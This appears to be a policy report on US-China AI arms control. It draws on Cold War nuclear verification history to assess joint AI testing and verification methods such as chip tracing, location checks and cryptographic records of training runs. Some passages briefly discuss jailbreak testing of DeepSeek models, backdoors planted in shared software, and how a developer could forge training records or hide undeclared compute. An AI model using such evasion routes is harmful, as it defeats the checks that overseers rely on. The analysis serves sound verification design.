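The Shenzhen understanding on military AI offers a new test of whether unofficial dialogue influences official agreements. In the June 2026 Tsinghua collection, Sun Chenghao proposed extending human control from nuclear weapons to other "strategic systems with high deterrence potential", and suggested that track two start identifying them. Five months later, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in any major military operation. Both ideas go beyond nuclear weapons, but Sun's rule depends on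 the kind of weapon and Bessent's on the size of the operation. Sun and his colleagues will therefore have a fair claim to influence if the two governments eventually publish a list of weapon systems, but a much weaker one if they publish a definition of "major military operation".

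## Joint technical work

For much of the 1970s and 1980s, American and Soviet officials argued about the size of Soviet underground nuclear tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which both countries signed in 1974, limited each test to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, which Moscow denied. More meetings were unlikely to settle the dispute because the two governments had never measured an explosion together.

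In joint technical work, specialists from two countries measure something together or test each other's instruments. Both governments then have the same data and learn whether a check that sounds reasonable on paper works in practice. Each government also gains a few people who know how the other side's engineers work and can tell a real technical objection from an excuse. In the acceptance condition, this can raise p, the belief that the rival will comply, and lower X, the loss from being open to inspection.

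In 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva and agreed that about 170 land stations, plus some ships, could detect violations of a nuclear test ban down to roughly 5 kilotons. They had too little shared data, and for underground tests they relied heavily on a single American explosion. A few months later, the United States produced new measurements suggesting that small underground tests would be harder to detect. Soviet scientists had taken no part in those measurements, and the Soviet government treated them as an attempt to escape a settled agreement.

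### Why the two sides disagreed about yields

Seismologists estimate the size of an underground explosion from the seismic waves it sends out. They use a formula of the form

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude of the waves, Y is the yield in kilotons, b is about 0.75, and a depends on the local rock. The rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of the waves than the rock under the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, so the same bomb produced a larger magnitude at Semipalatinsk.

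Estimates of the difference varied, but suppose it was 0.35. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test would then overestimate its yield by a factor of 10 to the power 0.35/0.75, or about 2.9. A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would look like an illegal one of about 440. American analysts corrected for the difference but disagreed about how large the correction should be.

The treaty offered a way to reduce this uncertainty by requiring both countries to exchange geological data and the yields of some past tests. But that exchange was due only after ratification. The United States had not ratified the treaty, partly because it doubted that it could check Soviet compliance, and so had not received the data that might have eased those doubts.

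### From shared records to a shared explosion

In 1976, on a Swedish proposal, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design a worldwide exchange of seismic records. Its members came from both Cold War blocs and neutral countries. Governments told the group not to judge whether its network would be good enough to police a test ban. This kept the scientists out of the main political dispute, and they kept working after negotiations on a complete ban lapsed in 1980.

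In the group's first large trial, in late 1984, 37 countries exchanged summary figures from about 75 stations, such as the time and strength of each signal. In a second trial in 1991, participants exchanged full recordings, and centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington tried to combine them into one list of events. Reconciling the work of four centres was slow and awkward, so the group redesigned the system around a single centre. A third trial began in 1995 and became the prototype for the monitoring network of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

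These trials settled how rival governments could collect and share seismic records, and they exposed a design flaw that the scientists might have missed if they had only written papers. The trials did not help resolve the dispute over Soviet test yields, because resolving it required measurements near the Soviet test site.

An American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged joint seismic monitoring with the Soviets before the US government did. In May 1986 it signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, with the support of Velikhov, the physicist who advised Gorbachev. By July American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan, where they eventually ran three stations around the Soviet nuclear test site. The partners later set up matching stations near the Nevada test site.

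The Soviet Union had paused testing in August 1985, so the Americans at first had no explosions to record there. When testing resumed in February 1987, the Soviet authorities made them switch off their instruments during each test. That September the partners set off and recorded chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tonnes. The results showed that seismic waves travelled efficiently through the local rock, which supported the seismologists who thought Washington was overestimating Soviet yields. The stations also weakened the assumption that Moscow would never allow foreign instruments near such a secret site. But they could not measure the yield of any Soviet nuclear test, and a private group could not commit the US government to anything.

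The United States and the Soviet Union measured nuclear explosions together in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The American team used CORRTEX, a method in which a crew lowers a cable into a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and electrical pulses show how quickly the cable shortens, which happens faster in a larger explosion. Both governments worried that equipment so close to a bomb might pick up signals about its design, so the engineers added devices to block those signals.

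A Soviet team measured an explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and an American team measured one near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Seismic stations recorded both. Seismologists could now compare a Soviet test's magnitude with a yield that both sides had measured at the site, which gave them a much firmer value for the constant *a* at Semipalatinsk. The American seismologists Lynn Sykes and Göran Ekström reported in 1989 that their seismic estimate of the Soviet explosion's yield agreed well with the on-site measurements.

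The experiment did not settle which method the treaty should rely on. Washington preferred CORRTEX, while Moscow trusted seismic stations more. CORRTEX works only if the host announces a test and lets a foreign crew prepare for it, so it cannot detect secret tests. Some critics suspected that the Reagan administration insisted on it partly to delay talks on a complete ban.

In June 1990, President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed a protocol in which they agreed to use both methods. If one country planned a test above 50 kilotons, the other could measure it at the site and record it at agreed seismic stations in the testing country. The US Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0 in September, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than 16 years after the two countries signed it. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks before the treaty entered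 into force, so American crews never measured a Soviet explosion under the new rules.

The experiment probably deserves only part of the credit for ratification. In May 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, had already concluded that Soviet tests were consistent with the 150-kiloton limit, and by the time the Senate voted, the Cold War was ending. But the 1988 conclusion depended on American assumptions about Soviet rock, which a senator who distrusted Moscow could question much more easily than a measurement made by an American crew in Kazakhstan.

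Under the acceptance condition, technical success may still need political help. In the first section's example, a government weighed benefits of 3 against drawbacks of 6. Suppose joint experiments raise p from 0.3 to 0.5 and cut X from 1 to 0.5. Benefits rise to 5 and drawbacks fall to 5.5, so the government still refuses. But the gap is now small enough that a new leader who loses less face by agreeing could close it.

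Viktor Mikhailov, a leading scientist on the Soviet side of the 1988 experiment, became Russia's atomic energy minister in 1992. American and Russian weapons laboratories were soon working together to protect nuclear material from theft, and some of their scientists already knew each other from the experiment.

### American and Chinese nuclear laboratories

In the mid-1990s the American laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia began a programme with Chinese institutes, including the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons. They worked on guarding and tracking nuclear material and on arms control technology. In July 1998 the two sides demonstrated protective equipment at a nuclear institute in Beijing.

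The programme collapsed within about a year. In March 1999 Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a scientist whom investigators suspected of spying for China. In May a committee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, publicly accused China of stealing design information on America's most advanced warheads. That month American aircraft also bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war with Yugoslavia. Washington called the bombing a mistake, but relations between the two countries worsened well beyond the laboratories.

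US intelligence agencies concluded in 1999 that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its weapons programme. They could not tell how much China owed to spying and how much to conversations with foreign scientists, published work or its own research. But the Chinese document that caused the most alarm dated from 1988, several years before the laboratory programme began. Prosecutors never charged Lee with giving secrets to China. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified information, and the judge apologised to him for the conditions of his detention. Scholars at Stanford University, including Johnston, criticised the Cox report for errors and unsupported claims.

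There is little public evidence that the exchanges between US and Chinese laboratories leaked weapon designs, but they ended because an espionage scandal made any contact between the laboratories look reckless. The Soviet experiment had more political protection because both governments needed its results for a treaty they had already signed. No agreement between Washington and Beijing depended on the results of the Chinese exchanges, and few senior officials had a reason to defend them. The two countries cooperated on nuclear security again in later years, and in 2016 they opened a joint training centre in Beijing.

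AI exchanges could end in the same way. Contact with Chinese developers is already suspect in Washington because of the accusations over distillation and the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive. After another such story, officials would probably come under pressure to suspend a testing programme, even if the programme had no part in it.

### AI research that rivals could share

American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI a great deal, much more than their governments do. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that China has been the most common foreign partner for American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign authors.

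Bucknall and colleagues consider four ways in which a joint project could hurt a participant. It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere. It could help a rival catch up or pull ahead. It could expose secrets, including secrets about things other than AI, such as weak points in a country's power grid. And it could let a malicious partner do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

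"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" suggests that rivals could most easily work together on verification methods and common protocols. A way to confirm how much computing power a training run used, for instance, does not make the resulting model better. The 1992 Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory, is a useful precedent because it limited the aircraft to certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Engineers could likewise design an AI check to confirm one fact and record little else.

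Designing such a check jointly is also risky, because a partner could build in a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying generous rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. Openness would probably help more with software than with chips, since outsiders can read published code but cannot easily see inside a finished chip.

Protocols are written procedures that cover, for example, when a developer should test a model and what the developer should do if the model fails. They mostly record what all parties already know, so rival states should reveal little by drafting them together. The main risk is political, because governments and companies often try to write their own interests into technical standards.

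Sharing infrastructure is harder. A cluster of chips bought for safety research can also train dangerous models, and a partner could tamper with it. Bucknall and colleagues also consider evaluations harder, although they think rivals could safely work together on some, such as tests of whether a model produces false or biased statements.

This ranking is based only on risk. Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits of each area to later research, and the safest work may not be the most useful. Two governments learn very little about each other by agreeing on a procedure they both already follow. The 1988 experiment was valuable because it produced a measurement that neither side had before, and getting it required each country to let foreign specialists work next to a nuclear bomb. By this standard, research on verification looks more promising than work on protocols, since nobody yet knows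 whether many of the proposed checks would work.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that promote cooperation on AI safety, including the Safe AI Forum, which helps run the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The paper still describes the risks in enough detail that a sceptical official could cite its list as a reason to refuse a project.

### What the safety institutes have tested together

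Some governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test AI models. An international network of these institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and its members have published reports on three joint testing exercises.

| Exercise | Led by | Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | General knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages | Co-leader | Absent |
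| Second, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | Not named | Absent |
| Third, July 2025 | Britain, Singapore, Japan | AI agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | Not named | Absent |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls the joint pilot test a "proof-of-concept". The institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download, so no company had to give a foreign government special access. Bucknall and colleagues note that the institutes used both British and Singaporean testing software. Working out how several countries could run a test together mattered more than the model's scores.

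*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea as participants in the second exercise, alongside Australia and the three leaders. They put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two openly available models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. The institutes used another AI model to mark many of the answers, and its agreement with human markers also varied by language. A government that relied on automatic marking could therefore overestimate a model's safety in Swahili or Telugu.

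The third exercise covered agents, which *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes as systems that can plan, use tools and carry out tasks. Agents are harder to test than chatbots because the result depends on which tools they have, how many attempts they get and how long they may work. The institutes wanted to align their methods, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. They concentrated on how to run such tests rather than on ranking the models. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests.

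These exercises resemble the work of the Group of Scientific Experts more than they resemble the 1988 experiment. The participants learned to produce comparable results, but they were mostly friendly governments that did not suspect each other of cheating. The Group of Scientific Experts included both superpowers, but neither the United States nor China was named as a participant in the second or third AI exercise. China's counterpart to the safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, was created in early 2025 and was not named as a participant either, even though Mandarin was one of the languages tested.

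Washington can test many Chinese models without Beijing's help, because their developers publish them. In 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were much more likely than American ones to obey harmful requests when testers used a common trick to get round the safeguards. The finding may well be right, but an American agency chose the tests and ran them alone, and its parent department also promotes American AI abroad. Chinese officials can therefore dismiss the result, much as Moscow dismissed American estimates of its nuclear tests.

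### The exchange on testing before release

The testing exchange that Bessent described in November 2026 would be the first such work between the two governments themselves. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the US Treasury's text of his speech. Neither it nor Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) names the participating agencies, the kinds of model they would discuss or a date for the first exchange.

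The exchange on testing took up one sentence in a speech mostly about trade. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026), which hosted the event, described the speech as a keynote on economic relations and noted that China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke. In *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, Shi and Liu (2026) covered the evening for China's state news agency. They mentioned the new AI dialogue and its purpose but not the exchange. Their article was short and covered several speakers, so the omission is only weak evidence that Beijing is less interested in the exchange.

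"Best practices" could mean either protocols or evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues consider protocols relatively safe to share. These include rules on when a developer must test a model, who signs off on the results and how long the developer keeps the records. Sharing evaluations, the questions and techniques that reveal what a model can do, is much riskier. Officials could start with protocols and still call the exchange a success, although they would learn little about whether either country's tests are any good.

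Beijing may also suspect that Washington wants to export its own standards. When the two governments were discussing guardrails for powerful models in the spring, Bessent spoke of establishing American best practices and values and said the United States would "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He added that he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead. Chinese officials could reasonably ask what they are expected to contribute. Beijing would find the exchange easier to accept if Washington asked for Chinese methods that the United States lacks, such as ways of testing safeguards in Chinese dialects.

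By November Bessent was emphasizing the two countries' differences more. He told the same audience that their approaches to each challenge would not always converge, The Straits Times reported. Such differences are less of an obstacle to a technical exchange than to most diplomacy, because engineers can compare two methods without agreeing on which country's AI policy is right.

### How a test can help a rival

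A test of a dangerous capability can help a rival build that capability even if the questions contain no secrets. Developers make many versions of a model and often cannot tell which is best at an unusual task. Suppose a military laboratory has 20 versions whose skill at finding software flaws varies randomly around an average of 50 points, with a standard deviation of 5. Picking one at random gives an expected score of 50, while using an accurate test to pick the best gives about 59, because the highest of 20 such values lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The laboratory can then train new versions from the best one and repeat the process.

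Sharing a test for a dangerous capability could help a rival pick the version of a model that is best at it, but could also make models safer by helping a developer who wants to remove the capability pick the weakest version. Which effect is larger depends on what the rival wants and whether it already has a good test. A government with its own expert hackers probably gains little from a foreign cybersecurity test. A test related to biological weapons might help a rival more, especially a company with no biologists.

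The techniques testers use to get the best performance out of a model can be more sensitive than the test questions. Testers need these techniques to find out how much harm a model could do. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks and which some developers have since built into their products. A negotiator who shares a new technique of this kind for safety testing may also help the rival improve its models.

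One proposed remedy is to share methods but keep the results secret. This keeps a country from revealing its models' weaknesses, and it works well for harmless subjects such as bias or accuracy. It offers little protection when the method is itself sensitive. For a test on biological weapons, the two governments might do better to keep the questions secret and share only whether a model stayed below an agreed danger level. Each would then have to trust that the other's test was demanding, which is roughly the problem the exchange was meant to solve.

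A neutral host could hold the questions and run the tests for both countries. Sweden did something similar for seismology when it proposed the Group of Scientific Experts and provided its chairmen. Singapore is an obvious candidate for AI because it has helped lead all three joint exercises and works with both countries. But the host would learn secrets from both sides, and each might suspect it of favouring the other. Singapore also now depends on American export licences for advanced chips, which Beijing might count against it.

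Neither side would have to hand its model to the host. In 2025 the rival companies OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the findings. They tested the models through the online connection that programmers normally use, with some safeguards relaxed, without receiving copies of them. This arrangement protects the model better than it protects the test questions, which the company running the model can usually see. Bucknall and colleagues mention early trials of secure testing environments that keep test data private. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to trust such an environment until its own engineers have tried to break it, which the two governments could arrange as a joint project.

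The safest remedy may be to substitute a harmless task for a dangerous one. Britain and Norway did this in a 2009 exercise on how inspectors could confirm the dismantling of a nuclear warhead. They used a mock weapon containing radioactive cobalt, so Norwegian specialists could participate fully without learning how a real warhead is built. AI researchers tried something similar with the WMDP benchmark, released in 2024, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. They chose knowledge related to making weapons and removed the most sensitive material.

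A harmless test is useful only if a model's score on it predicts how the model would do on the dangerous one. A model may know a lot of biology and still be unable to guide anyone through a difficult laboratory procedure. Checking whether the harmless test is predictive requires running both tests on the same models, which each country could do privately with its own dangerous test. If both reported that the harmless test predicted the dangerous results well, they could use it together with more confidence, though each would be relying on the other's word about its private results.

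A sensible first project would be for both governments to run the same harmless test on one open model and compare scores. Suppose each team asks the model 200 questions drawn at random from a shared pool, and the American team records 60 percent correct answers while the Chinese team records 70 percent. A gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in twenty, so the teams probably ran the test differently. They could then compare their instructions, settings and marking until they found the cause. Neither country would reveal anything about its own best models.

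Results from joint AI tests would go out of date much faster than the 1988 measurements. The rock under Semipalatinsk does not change, so one good measurement there helped seismologists interpret every later recording. A new AI model may respond to instructions that had no effect on the last one, and a low score may mean only that the testers did not try hard enough. The two governments would have to repeat the tests with each new generation of models, so a small permanent team of testers in each country would be more useful than a single experiment.

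## Verification of commitments

Verification means checking whether a government is keeping a particular promise. The joint nuclear experiment of 1988 showed American and Soviet engineers what their instruments for such checks could measure. Negotiators often leave the details of verification until late, but an offer to accept inspection can help much earlier, because a rival can learn from a government's willingness to make the offer.

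A government that invites inspectors can raise its rival's confidence that it will comply, even before any inspection takes place. Suppose the government would gain 4 units from its rival's trust. If it is honest, inspection would expose secrets worth 1 unit. If it plans to cheat, inspection would mean a loss of 6 units, because inspectors would probably catch it. Only an honest government would gain by inviting them, so the invitation is evidence of honesty. A refusal is harder to interpret, because an honest government with secrets worth 5 units would also refuse.

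An offer also proves little if the government making it expects the rival to refuse. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of missile facilities at any time and almost anywhere. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal, because the inspections would have exposed American stealth technology, radar and industrial processes to Soviet spies.

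In the first section's example, a government refused a commitment, 3 against 6, because p was only 0.3. If verification raises p to 0.8 and X, the loss from being open to inspection, stays at 1, the government accepts, 8 against 6. But if inspectors need so much access that X rises to 4, it refuses again, 8 against 9. With p at 0.8, verification secures the commitment only if X stays below 3.

### The transparency-security trade-off

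Coe and Vaynman's name for the problem that inspection can expose secrets as well as cheating is the transparency-security trade-off. In their model, one state might arm in secret and another wants to stop it. The second state offers a reward for restraint and withdraws it if it discovers cheating. Leaving out the lower value of future gains, the first state keeps the deal if

(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k

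where

- λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in a given period;
- τ is the chance that monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded;
- S is the largest reward that the other state can offer;
- G is the gain from having the weapon, compared with being punished for cheating;
- k is the expense of the effort.

The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With the invented values λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, the right side is 5 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so monitors need at least a 44 percent chance of detecting the effort in each period. If the weapon is more valuable and G is 80, they need at least a 67 percent chance.

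There is also an upper limit on how much inspection the inspected state will accept. Suppose that once τ passes 0.6, inspectors learn so much about that state's defences that the other state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. If G is 60, any level of inspection between 0.44 and 0.6 would satisfy both states, but if G is 80, no level would, and they arm even though both would prefer a deal.

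Without the upper limit on transparency, Coe and Vaynman conclude, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting the weapon. The inspected state could open itself up until the other was sure to notice cheating at once, and the other would then be no worse off than if it had never signed. They therefore reject the usual explanation that fear of cheating prevents arms control. The harder question is why a government doesn't remove that fear by letting inspectors in.

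Whether inspectors can verify a commitment without exposing too much else depends largely on which other secrets are near what they need to see. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Visits to those bases might have caught more cheating, but they could also have revealed targets to the United States.

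### Evidence from Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The United States was supporting his domestic opponents, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. The inspectors wanted to see his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also where he lived. They also wanted access to the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded him. On captured tapes, he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

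American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Their suspicion had some basis, because Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected. But they were wrong, just as observers would be if they took an honest government's efforts to protect valuable secrets as evidence of cheating.

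Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could monitor compliance. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production quickly, and only inspectors on the ground could hope to detect the switch. France insisted on inspections. Britain resisted them because its stocks of war material had run down, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had seen how little Britain had, it would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

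Very large AI data centres are slow to build and hard to hide, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether they are being used for permitted or forbidden work. Governments could therefore probably agree to count data centres well before they could agree to check how they are used.

During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow mostly limited weapons that each could monitor without the other's help. They failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but reached an agreement in the SALT I talks several years later, after satellites became able to count missile silos. Coe and Vaynman calculate that arms races in the three settings they study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off is therefore important, though it may not have caused all of that spending.

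Coe and Vaynman chose their own cases. Officials who oppose an agreement for other reasons can always complain that inspectors would see too much. Soviet leaders eventually decided that their military's objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting Soviet power. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that analysts should ask whether adversaries are willing to negotiate at all before asking how to enforce an agreement.

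### Two treaties, with and without inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how careful design can ease the trade-off. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Some were carried on launchers that could move at night, so satellites alone were not enough to verify compliance.

After giving up on inspections anywhere at any time, the Americans proposed continuous access to a single Soviet missile factory. The factory also made a permitted missile, and part of it closely resembled part of a banned one. American engineers devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of the permitted one. The Americans knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations but judged that the inspections would catch enough of them. By 1991 the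 two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under each other's inspection.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Around the time it joined the convention, the Soviet Union was expanding its biological weapons programme, partly under cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

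Comparing the two treaties does not isolate the effect of inspections, because missiles are much easier to tell from civilian goods than equipment for biological weapons is. Negotiators left inspections out of the Biological Weapons Convention partly because they would have been difficult to carry out. When governments later tried to add them, the United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying that it would endanger biodefence work and company secrets without reliably catching cheats. The trade-off therefore helps explain both why the convention lacked inspections and why later efforts to add them failed.

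Inspection did not save the INF Treaty, however. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which American intelligence had detected without inspectors. Russia denied it and made its own accusations about American missile defence sites. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, citing the Russian missile and the fact that the treaty did not bind China, which had built many missiles of the banned kind. In the acceptance condition, the Russian missile had lowered p, and China's lack of restraint had lowered the value of Russian restraint.

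Longer inspections might not have caught the Russian missile, because inspectors could visit only sites the two countries had declared. Even when a government is sure of a violation, it may not know what to do about it. The American think tank NIPP (2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The United States withdrew five years after accusing Russia, which fits that description, although it spent part of that time trying to bring Russia back into compliance.

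### What an AI agreement would have to check

Verification also appeals to people who want to slow AI down. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter is one public call for a slowdown. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the newsletter amodo, argues that verification tools would let both countries pace AI without naively trusting each other.

The most detailed plan for such tools is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. It covers only AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, so smaller users would be unaffected. Owners of that much computing power would have to declare their clusters and what they use them for. Developers would declare their training data, code, finished models and records of how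 busy the chips were, but would keep the sensitive parts inside protected computers rather than hand them to a rival.

Inspectors would then need answers to four questions:

- Did each declared training run happen as the developer described it?
- Does the resulting model comply with the rule, for example by passing an agreed safety test?
- Are the declared data centres also doing something that nobody declared?
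- Are there any hidden data centres, or large collections of chips scattered among small ones?

A state that wants to cheat needs to evade only one part of a verification system. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching a false declaration but only a 10 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state would do better to build a hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues therefore estimate the strength of the whole system by its weakest part.

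### Counting chips and data centres

Satellites can find many large data centres from their buildings and power supplies, and company accounts may reveal others. Underground and underwater sites are harder to find. Baker and colleagues therefore also propose tracing random samples of chips from the factory to destruction. Each chip would have a hard-to-fake identity, and inspectors would visit the chips or watch them through tamper-evident cameras.

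Chip counting has some of the advantages of nuclear inspection, since a few factories make most advanced chips and each chip is expensive. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that border guards can detect nuclear material by its radiation, whereas smuggled chips give off no such signal. Millions of chips were also in use before anyone began to register them. Because China is trying to build its own chips, inspectors would have to count the output of Chinese factories, which Beijing may regard as more sensitive than its data centres.

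A chip's response time could also help to prove where it is. The owner connects the chip to a trusted server at a known location, and the server measures how long the chip takes to answer. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of it, since the signal has to travel both ways. A chip in Beijing would need almost 30 milliseconds. The chip has to sign its answer with a secret key, or another machine near the server could reply for it.

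*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates location checks as new but not invasive, and on-site inspection as established but invasive. It suggests that governments test such methods on export controls before using them for AI agreements. Engineers would get practice soon, but the tools could be unattractive to Beijing because Washington would have developed them to keep chips away from Chinese companies. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a location check for a safety agreement would also enforce the November 2026 chip rule.

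### Checking a training run without exposing the model

A developer's record of a training run is as valuable as the model itself, because a rival could use it to copy the work. Cryptography offers a way around this. A computer can turn any file into a short string of characters, called a cryptographic commitment, that works like a fingerprint. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the fingerprint, but changing even one word of the file would produce a different one. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, proposes combining such fingerprints with a secure data centre that both countries oversee. Together with the tests that Baker and colleagues describe, a check might work like this:

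1. During training, the developer regularly saves the state of the model and gives the inspectors fingerprints of each saved state, the data and the code.
2. After the run, the inspectors pick some segments of it at random.
3. The developer brings the files for those segments to the shared data centre, where a computer confirms that they match the fingerprints.
4. The computer repeats each segment from its starting state and compares the result with the next saved state.
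5. The inspectors receive only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail".

The developer cannot falsify its record of the run afterwards, because a false record would not match the fingerprints. It also doesn't know in advance which segments the inspectors will choose. The shared data centre could also run safety tests without showing the model to the testers or the test questions to the developer.

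Baker and colleagues describe how both sides might guard such a centre. The inspecting side would provide the chips and make sure they run the agreed programs. The inspected side would control the exits, search people as they leave, and block radio signals, so that only the agreed answer gets out.

The method has gaps. The same calculation can produce slightly different results on different machines, so the check has to allow a close match, and a clever developer might prepare a false record that passes. Researchers have proposed tests to catch such forgeries but have not finished them. Even a perfect match would prove only that the declared run took place, and the same data centre could also have carried out an undeclared one.

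To find undeclared work, inspectors could compare the computing power a centre used with the amount its declared runs needed. Suppose a developer reports that a run took 80 days, but it should have taken 60 based on the number of calculations. The extra 20 days might be due to poor engineering or other work. Power meters could help distinguish between the two, because idle chips use less electricity than busy ones. But an error of 10 percent at a site with 100,000 chips would leave the use of 10,000 chips unexplained, enough to count as a large project under the threshold that Baker and colleagues use.

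### What exists and what needs years of work

The next table summarises the main methods. It draws on assessments from Baker and colleagues, and from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* for on-site visits and location checks.

| Method | What it could check | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| On-site visits | Whether declared chips are where their owner says | Established, but invasive |
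| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Any kind of violation | Could start fairly soon; effectiveness unclear |
| Location checks by response time | Roughly where a chip is | New, and not invasive |
| Power meters and other sensors | Undeclared work in a known data centre | Needs better analysis and many installed sensors |
| Repeating segments of a run | Whether a declared run really happened | Needs a shared data centre and stronger tests against forgery |
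| Devices that record traffic between chips | Whether the chips are doing the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Security features inside chips | Almost everything a chip computes | Some exist, but a determined state could probably defeat them |

Security features inside chips would reveal the most about what a chip is doing, and some are already on sale. Harack describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined inspected a program together and then ran it on private data without showing the data to one another. He thinks companies and regulators could use this approach widely now, but he warns against relying on it to protect state secrets because its designers did not build it to withstand a great power. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of such features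 in 2024. Hardware flaws are also hard to fix after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips would cost about $120 billion.

Methods that rely on people need much less technology. OpenAI's paper on its GPT-4 model lists 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254, so a forbidden project of that size would create many potential informants. But a government could pick a small, loyal team, which would be enough if AI did more of the engineering. A Chinese engineer who spoke to American inspectors might also go to prison. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, so that no employee stands out by asking for one, but Beijing would have to agree to them.

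In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that rules about computing in data centres were not yet verifiable but would be after five years of serious effort. They considered agreements to pool resources, such as a shared research project, already verifiable. For rules about AI-enabled weapons, they expected verifiability to improve only from "very limited" to "limited" over the same period.

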